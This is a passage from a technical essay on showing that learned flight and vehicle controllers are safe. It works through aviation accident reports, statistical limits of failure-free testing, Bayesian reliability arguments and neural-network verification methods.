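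The command lasted less than two seconds, but FlightGlobal, quoting the ATSB, reports that it threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. A second, weaker pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later. The accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39 needed hospital treatment. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Learmonth, Western Australia.

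The false value that mattered was the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle becomes too large, so the A330's computers lower the nose when the angle approaches the limit. This is one of the flight envelope protections, which keep an aircraft within safe limits of angle, speed and load. It has to act quickly and with considerable force, which makes it dangerous when its input is wrong.

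The designers knew that a sensor could fail, so the computers compared each of the three measurements with the median. They ignored any unit that differed too much from the median for more than one second, and did so for the rest of the flight. Normally, the computers used the average of the first and second units. If either suddenly departed from the median, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds so that a brief spike would have no effect.

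Flight 72's faulty data got through this filter because of their timing. The first spike from the faulty unit started the 1.2-second hold but ended in less than a second, so the computers did not reject the unit. When the hold ended, they went back to using current data. A second spike was present at that moment and entered the average unchecked. If the true angle was 2° and the spike was 50°, for example, the average would be 26°, which the protection would treat as an extreme stall risk. The computers responded with about 10° of nose-down elevator.

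The aircraft had three primary flight control computers and two healthy reference units, but this redundancy did not help because all three computers applied the same filtering rule to the same data. The correct angle was available throughout, and a computer that used the median reading would have ignored a single faulty unit, whatever the timing of its spikes.

The ATSB found that the filter was generally very effective, and that this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft in which the limitation had led to a pitch-down command. It also found that Airbus had not fully considered the effects of frequent spikes from one unit when it developed the flight control system in the early 1990s. The investigators did not establish what triggered the unit's failure. They knew of only two other failures of the same kind, and neither pitched an aircraft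 down.

Airbus redesigned the filter, and the ATSB said passengers and crews could be confident that the same type of accident would not happen again. That claim is credible because the new filter removes a known mechanism, whatever causes the spikes, but it does not cover other patterns of false data that nobody has thought of yet.

### The A320 software change of 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 with 124 people on board, was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth air and clear weather. The nose dropped without a command from the pilots, and the aircraft lost about 100 feet. Minor injuries to 18 passengers and four flight attendants are listed in the preliminary text of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), available through NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive. The crew diverted to Tampa, and the rest of the flight was uneventful.

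The suspected component is one of the A320's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which turn commands from the pilots or the autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. A JetBlue fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, identifies the second ELAC as the cause. The French accident investigation bureau (BEA) adds in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* that the nose-down movement lasted about four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it probably occurred while control was passing from one ELAC to the other. This information is preliminary and comes from the initial notification.

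On 28 November, after analysing the event, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. According to its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), the weakness existed only in one type of the computer, ELAC B, when it ran software version L104. Earlier versions for the same hardware and all versions for the newer ELAC E were unaffected. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight.

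The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made this mandatory the same day. Its emergency directive allowed an aircraft up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where technicians could do the work. Depending on the aircraft, they either loaded the old software or replaced both computers, and Airbus estimated three hours of labour.

About 6,000 A320-family aircraft worldwide were potentially affected, and by 1 December Airbus reported that fewer than 100 still needed the change. In *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the US Federal Aviation Administration counts 2,007 US-registered aircraft in the models covered, of which only about 550 might need modification. Whether Airbus listed an aircraft depended on its software, its wingtips and a function that reduces loads on the wing, presumably because the same wrong elevator movement would have been more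 dangerous on some airframes than on others.

A change of software could make a computer vulnerable to radiation. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains that a high-energy particle can flip a single bit in a computer's memory or processor. Particles strike the hardware whichever software version is running, but the design of the system and the software determines whether the flipped bit has any effect. The main defence is redundancy. If three channels do the same calculation and one is corrupted, a voting circuit can follow the other two. Software can provide further protection. For the landing gear of the Airbus A380, Daniels and his colleagues stored every critical value three times, one of them with all its bits inverted, so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others.

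Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a new function that the other channel did not check, and that the software lacked enough protection of this sort. He calls this a guess. Nobody has published a detailed technical explanation or evidence that a particle struck that particular computer on that flight. The NTSB cites only "a concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor", and its investigation was still open in May 2026. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order. It kept the ban on L104 in the affected aircraft, allowed other approved computers besides L103+, and still described the malfunction only as a possible contributing factor.

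Airbus had introduced L104 to make the aircraft safer. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) lists it among the changes that keep flight envelope protections available more of the time. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) credits these protections with helping to cut the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents by 90% compared with aircraft that lack fly-by-wire controls. Fly-by-wire aircraft are also newer and have other improvements, so the protections probably account for only part of the reduction, but a benefit of that size would far outweigh the injuries on the Qantas and JetBlue flights.

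A new version of a system can easily lose a property that the old one had, especially if nobody wrote that property down as a requirement. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a contributor to the System Safety mailing list found it astonishing that the developers had got the system right and then got it wrong when they developed it further. But resistance to corrupted data is easy to overlook, because ordinary functional tests give the same results with or without it. L103+'s years of service were no evidence that L104 had kept the same resistance.

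The change also exposed thousands of aircraft to the same weakness at once, whereas a worn valve or a badly calibrated sensor usually affects one aircraft at a time. The remedy was quick, however, because the old version was still available, approved and compatible with the hardware. The operator of a learned controller could also go back to an earlier network if it had kept the old parameters and had not changed the sensors or actuators since.

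### The 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing had added an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser when the angle of attack was too high. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave a false high reading. MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees and could act again after the pilots corrected the movement, so repeated commands could overcome their efforts to keep the nose up. The pilots could switch off the electric stabiliser motor, and Boeing's safety assessment relied on them to recognise the problem and respond promptly. In its 2019 recommendations, the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Boeing for not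 examining how pilots would react when the same sensor failure also set off several other warnings. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once per event, and cannot command more movement than the pilots can counter with the control column.

### Using accident reports as evidence

Accident reports are most useful when they explain a mechanism. The Tyler overdoses required a correction within eight seconds, and the Qantas pitch-down required a second spike at the end of a 1.2-second hold. Random testing could easily have missed either combination. Once investigators have found such a sequence, developers of other systems can test for it. For example, developers of an insulin pump controller could feed it pairs of false glucose readings at different intervals, or change an entry while it is calculating a dose.

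The reports also include assumptions that looked reasonable at the time. AECL assumed that testing had removed the programming errors, Airbus did not fully consider frequent spikes from one unit, and Boeing expected pilots to diagnose a failure quickly amid several alarms. None of these assumptions depends on how engineers produced the control logic. A neural network in the A330 would have received the same false angles, and if its training data contained no such spikes, engineers could not have relied on it to respond safely. Memory corruption can also change a network's parameters, just as it can change the variables in a conventional program.

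A single report can disprove a safety claim but can rarely support one. The Therac-25 at Tyler had treated at least 500 patients before one overdose refuted the claim that its software could not select a dangerous combination. Those earlier treatments had not shown that the combination was impossible.

Failure rates are harder to obtain, because investigators start from events that caused harm or attracted attention. The Therac-20's blown fuses long went unexplained because they hurt nobody. If everyone on the JetBlue flight had been wearing a seat belt, a drop of 100 feet might have led only to a maintenance entry. To calculate a rate, an assessor also needs the total hours of operation, which many reports omit. The ATSB reported one pitch-down in 28 million hours, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. But a single event makes this estimate very uncertain, and it applies to a filter that Airbus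 has since replaced.

The main difficulty with learned controllers is that investigators may not be able to explain a failure as they did for the Therac-25 and the A330. On the Therac-25 they found a flag that a routine had cleared too early, and on the A330 a rule about when to trust new data. Engineers could correct each fault and analyse the effect of the correction. If a network had pitched the A330 down, investigators with complete recordings could replay the inputs, confirm that they produced the wrong command, and might also find which input mattered most. They would probably not find one faulty rule that engineers could correct without changing the rest of the network's behaviour, and retraining on the accident data could alter its response to other situations.

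The reports on conventional software also don't reveal which inputs would cause a network to fail. Hand-written logic often fails at boundaries that its programmers overlooked, such as the end of a time delay or the largest number that fits in a byte. A network can also fail between two familiar situations, where no engineer defined a boundary. Accidents involving learned components, such as the Uber crash of 2018, are more relevant here, but each concerns one version of one system. To learn as much as possible from future accidents, investigators would need the network's exact parameters at the time and a recording of every input it received, including the camera or radar data that a conventional flight recorder does not store.

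## How much testing and operating experience can show

Tests and operating records include the hours in which nothing went wrong, which accident reports mostly leave out. How many hours an assessor needs depends mainly on the target failure rate, so the steam vessel and the unstable aircraft need very different amounts of evidence.

### Three divided by the rate

Suppose a controller fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without such a failure is e^(−λt). An assessor who has seen no failures wants to rule out rates that are too high, usually with 95% confidence. This means that a controller with a rate at or above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through the test. Setting e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives λt = ln 20, which is about 3, so

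t ≈ 3 / λ

To show with 95% confidence that a trip's probability of failure on demand is no higher than pfd, the trip must handle n demands without failing, where (1 − pfd)ⁿ = 0.05. This gives n ≈ 3 / pfd. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Claim | Failure-free evidence for 95% confidence | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel's trip: pfd of 10⁻³ | 3,000 demands | about two days at one simulated demand a minute |
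| Vessel's controller: 10⁻⁵ per hour | 3 × 10⁵ hours | 34 years on one unit, or four months on 100 |
| Aircraft's controller: 10⁻⁸ per hour | 3 × 10⁸ hours | 34,000 years on one unit, or 340 years on 100 |

An annex to IEC 61508 uses the same rule. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the annex's table, in which SIL 4 in continuous mode requires 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours.

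The factor of 3 holds only if there are no failures. With one failure in an unchanged system, it rises to about 4.7. This increase is inconvenient, but too small to justify the word "astronomical", which Bloomfield and Rushby use for the number of tests needed once failures occur. The bigger problem is that engineers usually correct the fault after a dangerous failure, and the count then starts again for the corrected version.

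Testing and fixing faults also becomes less productive over time. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a military-style command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining faults rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

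### Littlewood and Strigini's argument

Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a system that has not failed yet will keep working, rather than which failure rates a test can rule out. They used Bayesian statistics, in which the assessor starts with a prior probability distribution over possible failure rates and updates it with the test results to get a posterior distribution.

To represent an assessor who knows nothing, they gave every rate the same prior weight. After t₀ hours without failure, the posterior density of the rate is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the survival probability e^(−λt) over this distribution gives

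P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the result is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. Its chance of running for another million is about one in 1,000. An assessor would need to observe a billion failure-free hours to have even odds that the system will run for another billion without failure.

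Littlewood and Strigini concede that total ignorance is an unrealistic starting point, so they also calculate how confident an assessor must have been before a test to reach a given conclusion after it. In one example, an assessor tests a system for 1,000 hours and concludes that it has an even chance of surviving a million. The assessor must have given it a 45.8% chance before the test, so the test added almost nothing to their confidence. With other priors that lead to the same conclusion, the starting figure is closer to 50%.

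The choice of prior is open to dispute, but the test evidence still falls far short of what is needed. A thousand hours without failure are likely whether the true failure rate is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹ per hour, so an assessor cannot use them to tell which rate is right.

### Conditions for a valid test

The calculations also assume that inputs occur in about the same proportions in the test as in service, and that failures are identified correctly. The system, including the hardware it runs on, must stay the same throughout.

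The first condition is critical when learned controllers are tested in simulation. Ten thousand simulators running at 100 times real speed would produce 3 × 10⁸ hours in about 300 hours, so it is possible to accumulate enough hours. But those hours support a claim of 10⁻⁸ per hour only if the simulator reproduces dangerous situations that occur once in a hundred million hours, at about their real frequency. Most simulators would have omitted the Qantas data spikes because nobody expected them. Simulation is excellent for finding faults, but counting simulated hours as flight hours assumes that the testers already know about the rare events the test was supposed to reveal.

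The criterion for failure can also be wrong. If a simulator counts only crashes, it will record no failures for an insulin controller that repeatedly brings a patient close to a dangerous glucose level.

Daniels and Tudor object to the whole approach because the calculations treat every run as having the same chance of success, while most software retains state from earlier runs and its surroundings change. In one of their examples, a 16-bit counter returns to zero, much as the Therac-25's did, so the program works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. In another, a program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. They also point out that running a million copies for an hour each gives little evidence about the second hour.

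The usual defence is that software failures look random from the outside, even if the software is deterministic, because nobody knows when an input that causes one will arrive. That is reasonable for the vessel's trip, which keeps no internal state. The examples weaken this defence for a controller that accumulates internal state or depends on the date, and assessors need an analysis of the design to rule such effects out. The standards also disagree. IEC 61508 accepts statistical testing of software, whereas DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, gives no guidance on predicting software failure rates, on the grounds that the available methods did not justify confidence.

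### Conservative Bayesian inference

If testing alone cannot demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁸, the rest of the confidence has to come from what assessors knew before the test. They can include that knowledge using Bayesian statistics, but this normally requires a complete prior, which gives a probability for every range of failure rates. Few people could defend such a prior in detail. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that with few or no failures the conclusion depends heavily on those details, so an arbitrary prior can produce dangerous overconfidence.

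Conservative Bayesian inference requires assessors to state only the prior beliefs they can justify, such as "we are 80% sure that the pfd is below 10⁻³" or "we are 95% sure that there are no faults". The method then uses whichever prior compatible with those beliefs gives the worst result.

Suppose assessors are sure with probability p that a controller has no dangerous faults, and otherwise know nothing about its failure rate λ. After n hours without failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

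[p + (1 − p)e^(−λ(n+t))] / [p + (1 − p)e^(−λn)]

The worst λ is intermediate, because a controller with a very high failure rate would have failed in the test, and one with a very low rate would probably not fail in the next t hours. With p = 95%, a test of 10,000 hours and then 100,000 hours in service, the worst λ is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. A controller with that failure rate would have a 78% chance of passing the test and, having passed, a 91% chance of failing in service.

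The table below shows the chances of further operation without failure, using the worst λ in each case. The column for no prior belief uses Littlewood and Strigini's formula.

| Further operation after n failure-free hours | No prior belief | 50% sure of no faults | 95% sure of no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1n | 91% | 97% | 99.8% |
| n | 50% | 83% | 98.7% |
| 10n | 9% | 60% | 96.4% |
| 100n | 1% | 52% | 95.3% |

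This is the basis for Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb. On its own, a test of n hours supports about n more hours at even odds, but with 95% prior confidence that there are no faults, it supports about 10n. The table also shows that most of the second result comes from the prior. Before any test, assessors who are 95% sure that a controller has no faults are already at least 95% sure that it will never fail. The test raises their confidence that it will not fail in the next 10n hours to 96.4%.

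Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, applied the same method to doubts about whether test results are independent. Their model has a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another, so successes and failures can cluster. They considered hypothetical assessors who assign a 5% probability to such clustering. As failure-free tests accumulated, the worst-case confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁴ rose to a maximum and then fell towards zero.

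The result seems perverse but is reasonable, because a very long run of successes may mean that the system is good, that the tests are too easy, or that the method of detecting failures is broken. If the tests are so closely correlated that they all pass or all fail together, a system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many there are. More tests of the same kind cannot show which explanation is right, so assessors have to check the tests themselves. This warning applies to learned controllers, which developers often test in the same simulator they used for training.

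### Staged deployment

A manufacturer can build the case for a lifetime of safe operation in stages rather than proving it all before the first day of service. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. An aircraft type may fly 10⁹ hours in all, but only a few aircraft enter service in the first year, and together they might fly 10⁵ hours. With 95% prior confidence, a test of 10⁴ hours is enough to support that first year. The first year's record then supports a larger fleet in the second. If each stage has ten times as many flight hours as the one before, the fifth stage reaches 10⁹ hours. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes the same scheme in six-month steps.

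Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated cars, has criticised staged deployment that relies only on tests and accumulating experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts that the reasoning is sound if it starts from justified prior confidence, but objects that early users face a greater risk. They concede this, but argue that the scheme is ethically acceptable because the estimated risk is tolerable from the beginning and falls as experience accumulates.

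If assessors start out 95% confident that there are no faults, the worst-case chance of a failure in the first 10⁵ hours is 3.6%. Averaged over those hours, this is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 36 times the aircraft's target of 10⁻⁸. In the next stage, a similar chance is spread over ten times as many hours, but the average does not drop below the target until the third stage. To meet the target from the first flight, assessors would have to be nearly 99.9% confident at the start that there are no faults. The calculation is pessimistic, but the target would normally apply to the first passengers as well as later ones.

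Staged deployment also depends on what happens after a failure. A single dangerous failure disproves the claim that there are no faults, so the argument based on that claim no longer holds. In aviation, investigators then look for the cause, and regulators can order a correction or ground the fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults improves long-term safety under plausible assumptions, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps flying in the meantime. This result is a good reason to investigate every incident, but it does not restore the original 95%.

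Researchers have extended the idea to automated cars. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent work that bases the size of each deployment on a worst-case prediction for a limited future period, so that exposure stays small while the evidence is weak.

### Where the prior confidence would come from

For conventional flight software, prior confidence comes from examining how engineers designed and built it. They trace each requirement to the code, review the code, test its boundaries and sometimes prove that it meets its specification. The industry's record is some evidence that this works. Daniels and Tudor report that in nearly thirty years nobody had attributed a hull loss in passenger service (an accident that destroys the aircraft or damages it beyond repair) to software developed under DO-178B or its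 successor failing to implement its requirements. The requirements themselves were sometimes wrong, as with the 737 MAX, so the record supports only the claim that such software implements its requirements.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible at present to have justified confidence that a machine-learned system has no faults, because developers arrive at its behaviour by experimenting on a limited set of examples. If a network still makes occasional errors in tests, the claim that it has no faults is false.

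Developers might instead appeal to their training method, if earlier controllers produced by the same method had turned out well. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, and it takes eighteen to reach 95%. A success here means a controller that achieved the extreme reliability required, and establishing that would take many years of service for each one. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the earlier ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between software projects. A new network structure or a different training set might make the projects too different to compare.

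Assessors could state a confidence in some low failure rate instead of claiming that the system has no faults. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) does this for automated cars and extends the method to records that contain failures, since AI systems fail in operation. This removes an unrealistic requirement, but someone still has to justify the prior. For the vessel's network, whose target is 10⁻⁵ per hour, the operators need little prior belief if they have enough units. For the aircraft, a justified prior belief in 10⁻⁸ per hour is nearly the whole safety claim.

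### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

The designers of the unstable aircraft can also use the record of the old control logic. They might argue that the old logic was very reliable and that the network is at least as good. Regulators already accept informal arguments of this kind. French railway law, for example, requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as its predecessor.

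Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what the argument is worth. Let p_A be the known pfd of the old system, and c the assessor's confidence that the new system's pfd is no higher. With probability c, the new pfd is at most p_A. With probability 1 − c the assessor has no information about it, and in the worst case the new system fails every time. The expected pfd of the new system is therefore at most

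c × p_A + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p_A)c

If the old system's pfd is 10⁻⁴ and the assessor is 99% sure that the new system is no worse, the bound on the new system's pfd is 0.0101, about a hundred times the old figure. Nearly all of that bound comes from the 1% doubt, so a better old system would barely lower it. Even an assessor who was certain that the new system was no worse could claim only 10⁻⁴, because the new system might be exactly as bad as the old one.

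Failure-free tests of the new system help a great deal at first, because they quickly rule out the possibility that it fails every time. Under the formula Littlewood and colleagues derive for this case, ten such tests lower the bound in the example to about 4.5 × 10⁻⁴, and a hundred lower it to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. No number of tests can take the bound below the old system's 10⁻⁴, because the assessor has not ruled out that the new system is only as good as the old one. Tests are much less effective when the assessor is less confident. At 50% confidence instead of 99%, the bound after 1,000 tests is still about 3.8 × 10⁻⁴.

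The assessor can remove this floor by adding a belief that the old system may have no faults at all. If the old system has none and the new one is no worse, the new one has none either, and a long run of successes makes this increasingly likely. For a network, however, the added belief limits c. If the old logic has a 50% chance of being fault-free and the network certainly has faults, there is at least a 50% chance that the network is worse, so c cannot exceed 50%. This limit falls further as the old logic becomes more likely to be fault-free.

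Littlewood and colleagues suggest several sources for c, though they knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on it. A programmer who corrects a bug is more likely to improve the software than to damage it, and adding a runtime check to an otherwise unchanged system should rarely make it worse. Neither argument applies to replacing hand-written logic with a network. Better average performance, such as smoother flight or lower fuel consumption, is weak evidence because c concerns rare dangerous failures.

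### Why the old record makes an optimistic prior

An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might take the shortcut of using the old system's distribution of possible pfds as the prior for the new one and updating it with the new test results. This looks cautious because it gives the new system no credit for being better.

The shortcut is optimistic. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old system has an expected probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 10⁻³, and the new one passes 100,000 tests. The shortcut gives an expected pfd of about 9 × 10⁻⁶, but the worst case is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, nearly three times higher.

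The old distribution includes some very high pfds, which failure-free tests soon rule out. But if the old system was very bad, a new system that is "no worse" might be mediocre, and a mediocre system survives many more tests than a very bad one, so it accounts for more of the remaining risk. The shortcut leaves out this possibility because it is based on the assumption that the new system is as likely to be very bad, and so as easy to detect, as the old one.

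### From demands to continuous control

Most of these results are for systems that act on demand, whereas a flight controller works continuously. Assessors can still apply them by dividing operation into equal units, such as hours, flights or miles, and treating each unit as a demand. When failures are rare, the chance of surviving n hours is practically the same whether operation is modelled as continuous or as a series of demands. The 2020 study of automated cars used miles as the unit.

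Suppose the aircraft's old logic fails dangerously at 10⁻⁸ per hour and the designers are 99% sure that the network is no worse. Before any testing, the replacement bound is again about 10⁻² per hour, now a million times worse than the old logic. The bound falls to about 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ after 10⁴ failure-free hours and about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ after a million. A million hours is a very long test, but far shorter than the 3 × 10⁸ hours needed without any prior belief. If the designers can justify only 50% confidence, the bound after the same million hours is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, almost thirty times the target.

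These figures assume that the designers know the old rate exactly. To establish it from the operating record alone, they would need about 3 × 10⁸ hours without a dangerous failure, which a fleet flying three million hours a year would take a hundred years to accumulate. The method subtracts any doubt about the old rate from c. With 5% doubt about the old logic and 1% about the replacement, the designers can use a c of only 94%.

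The unit of evidence also needs to be chosen carefully. Salako and Zhao note that independence is easiest to defend when demands are rare and the system returns to the same condition between them. Successive hours of one flight are harder to treat as independent because they share the same weather, memory contents and any faulty sensor. A whole flight is often a better unit, especially if the computers restart before each one, and it also includes take-off and landing, when the risk is highest. But a million hours of ten-hour flights then provide only 100,000 units of evidence.

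### What retraining does to the record

These calculations count only hours run on one version of the controller. Daniels and Tudor hold that the count must restart after any change to the software, unless engineers can justify keeping the earlier data. They sometimes can for hand-written code, for example if the change affects a separate module and an analysis shows that nothing else depends on it. Retraining is not confined to one module, so engineers usually cannot use this justification.

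Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix may make software much less reliable than before. There is no obvious limit to the harm, and the only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. Retraining a network on its own failures carries the same risk.

A company with 100 identical vessels running the same network can collect 3 × 10⁵ hours in four months, so it can retrain once a year, restart the count and still have evidence for each version. A company with a single vessel would need 34 years, so it would have to rely on other evidence to support the 10⁻⁵ figure. The aircraft's fleet would need a century with one unchanged network, and any retraining in that time would set the count back to zero. A controller that keeps learning in service has no fixed version, so its operating hours can't count as evidence for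 any one version.

If the designers treat the retrained network as a replacement for its predecessor, they can still use part of the old record. They then need a value of c for each retraining, and their doubts add up. If they are 99% sure each time that the new version is no worse than the last, then after ten retrainings they can be only about 90% sure that the current version is no worse than the first.

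*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) illustrates how much old evidence can contribute when an automated vehicle moves to a new operating context, a problem that Littlewood and colleagues consider mathematically equivalent to replacing the system. In its example, the assessors start with 80% confidence in the vehicle and then see 200 failure-free scenarios in the new context, which alone raise their confidence to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old context raises it to 89.9%, close to the most that old evidence can achieve. Further confidence has to come mainly from tests in the new context or, for a retrained network, tests of the new version.

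## Mathematical proof that a learned controller is safe

A proof can cover every situation a controller may meet within stated limits, including those nobody thought to test, whereas tests and operating hours only sample them. Retraining resets the count of failure-free hours to zero, but engineers can repeat a proof each time. A proof could therefore give the designers of the unstable aircraft some of the prior confidence that testing cannot supply, though how much depends on what they have proved.

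Some proofs cover only the network and show that no input in a given range produces a given output. Others cover the closed loop, which is the network together with the plant (the aircraft, car or robot that it controls), and show that the system never reaches a harmful state from any permitted starting state. Safety is a property of the closed loop, because a command that looks reasonable now may lead to a collision a minute later. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, notes that control engineers have historically defined safety in this way, as staying inside a safe set of states.

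### An example with one variable

Suppose that a single number x describes how far a balancing robot leans, and that its controller acts at regular steps. The lean at the next step is

x' = 1.2x + u + w

where u is the controller's command and w is a disturbance, such as a push, of at most 0.1 in either direction. The robot is safe as long as x stays between −1 and 1. Without control, the lean grows by 20% at each step.

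The old controller uses the rule u = −x, which gives x' = 0.2x + w. If x is at most 1 in size, the next x is at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 in size. The robot is then still in the safe set, so the same argument applies to every later step. This proves that the closed loop never leaves the safe set if it starts there.

Suppose a network replaces the old controller, and its command differs from −x by at most e throughout the safe set. The next x is then at most 0.2 + e + 0.1 in size. The robot stays safe if this sum is at most 1, so e can be as large as 0.7. The network can be a rather poor copy because the old controller left a wide margin. If the engineers retrain the network, they only have to find the new e, and the rest of the proof still holds.

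A small average error does not prove that the robot always stays in the safe set. Suppose the network copies the old controller exactly, except that it outputs +1 whenever x is between 0.100 and 0.102. This strip is a thousandth of the safe set, so the average error is about 0.001. But from anywhere in the strip, the next x is at least 1.2 × 0.1 + 1 − 0.1 = 1.02, which is outside the safe set. If the disturbance takes all its values equally often, the robot enters the strip about once in 200 steps. If the strip were a million times narrower, the average error would be about 10⁻⁹ and the robot would enter the strip once in 200 million steps. Most tests would miss it, but the robot could still leave the safe set.

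Developers usually train a network to copy a controller by reducing the network's average error on a set of examples, so they have to establish its worst-case error separately. This also applies when the controller being copied is an insulin controller.

### Finding the worst case

A large network has too many possible inputs to test each one, so verification tools calculate limits on its output for whole ranges of inputs. The usual method is bound propagation, which calculates each layer's limits from those of the layer before. Most of these networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero.

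A network with two such units can copy the old controller exactly:

u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)

Its true error is zero, but a tool has to work that out. It could do so in three increasingly precise ways:

1. **Intervals.** For x between −1 and 1, each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so u is between −1 and 1. The error is u + x, and adding the two ranges gives a limit of 2. This is too high for a proof, because the calculation ignores the link between u and x (u is −1 only when x is 1).
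2. **Straight lines.** The tool can enclose each unit's output between two lines that depend on x. ReLU(x) lies between x/2 and (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) lies between −x/2 and (1 − x)/2. Combining them shows that u is always within 0.5 of −x. This is below 0.7, so the proof succeeds.
3. **Splitting.** The tool can treat positive and negative x separately. In each half, one unit outputs zero and the other acts as a plain straight line, so the calculated error is exactly zero.

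Whether the proof succeeds depends on the choice of lines. A horizontal lower line for each unit would also be valid, but it would give an error limit of 1, and the proof would fail even though the network is perfect. A failed proof attempt is therefore not evidence that a controller is unsafe.

α,β-CROWN combines these ideas. It searches for the best lines, splits the problem where they are too loose, and does much of the work on graphics processors. It won the 2025 competition for such tools, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

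Splitting can require a huge amount of computation, because every ReLU unit whose input may have either sign doubles the number of cases. With 300 such units, there could in principle be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids such growth in the worst case. In practice, tools can rule out most cases early.

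The competition also includes a problem similar to the robot example, in which a network steers a taxiing aircraft. The tools have to show that the steering command stays within a fixed margin of a simple linear rule in each region of the state space. The network has about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs.

### Following the closed loop over time

When no simple argument covers every step, a tool can calculate the reachable set, which contains all the states the system could be in after each step. Suppose the robot starts with x between 0.9 and 1, and the network's error is at most 0.1. After one step, x is between −0.02 and 0.4. After two steps, it is between −0.204 and 0.28, and in the long run it is between −0.25 and 0.25. If none of these sets contains a harmful state, the system is safe for the time calculated.

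Tools normally calculate a set somewhat larger than the true one, and the excess can grow. If a tool used only the ranges of x and u, each from −1 to 1, and not the link between them, it would calculate that the next x could be as large as 2.3, but the true limit under the old controller is 0.3. After another step, the calculated limit would exceed 5. The calculated set would soon include the harmful states, even though the real robot would still be nearly upright.

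Certificates avoid this step-by-step calculation. A barrier certificate is a function that is negative or zero for every starting state and positive for every harmful one. If engineers show that no single step can take it from zero or below to a positive value, the system can never reach a harmful state. For the robot, |x| − 1 is such a function.

A Lyapunov function measures distance from the desired state. Engineers show that it decreases at every step or, if there are disturbances, at every step that starts outside a small region around that state. For the robot, the function can be the size of x. If the network's error is at most 0.1, the size of x shrinks whenever it is above 0.25, so the robot stays within bounds and also recovers from a large lean. If the error is the full 0.7, the robot stays safe but may never come upright.

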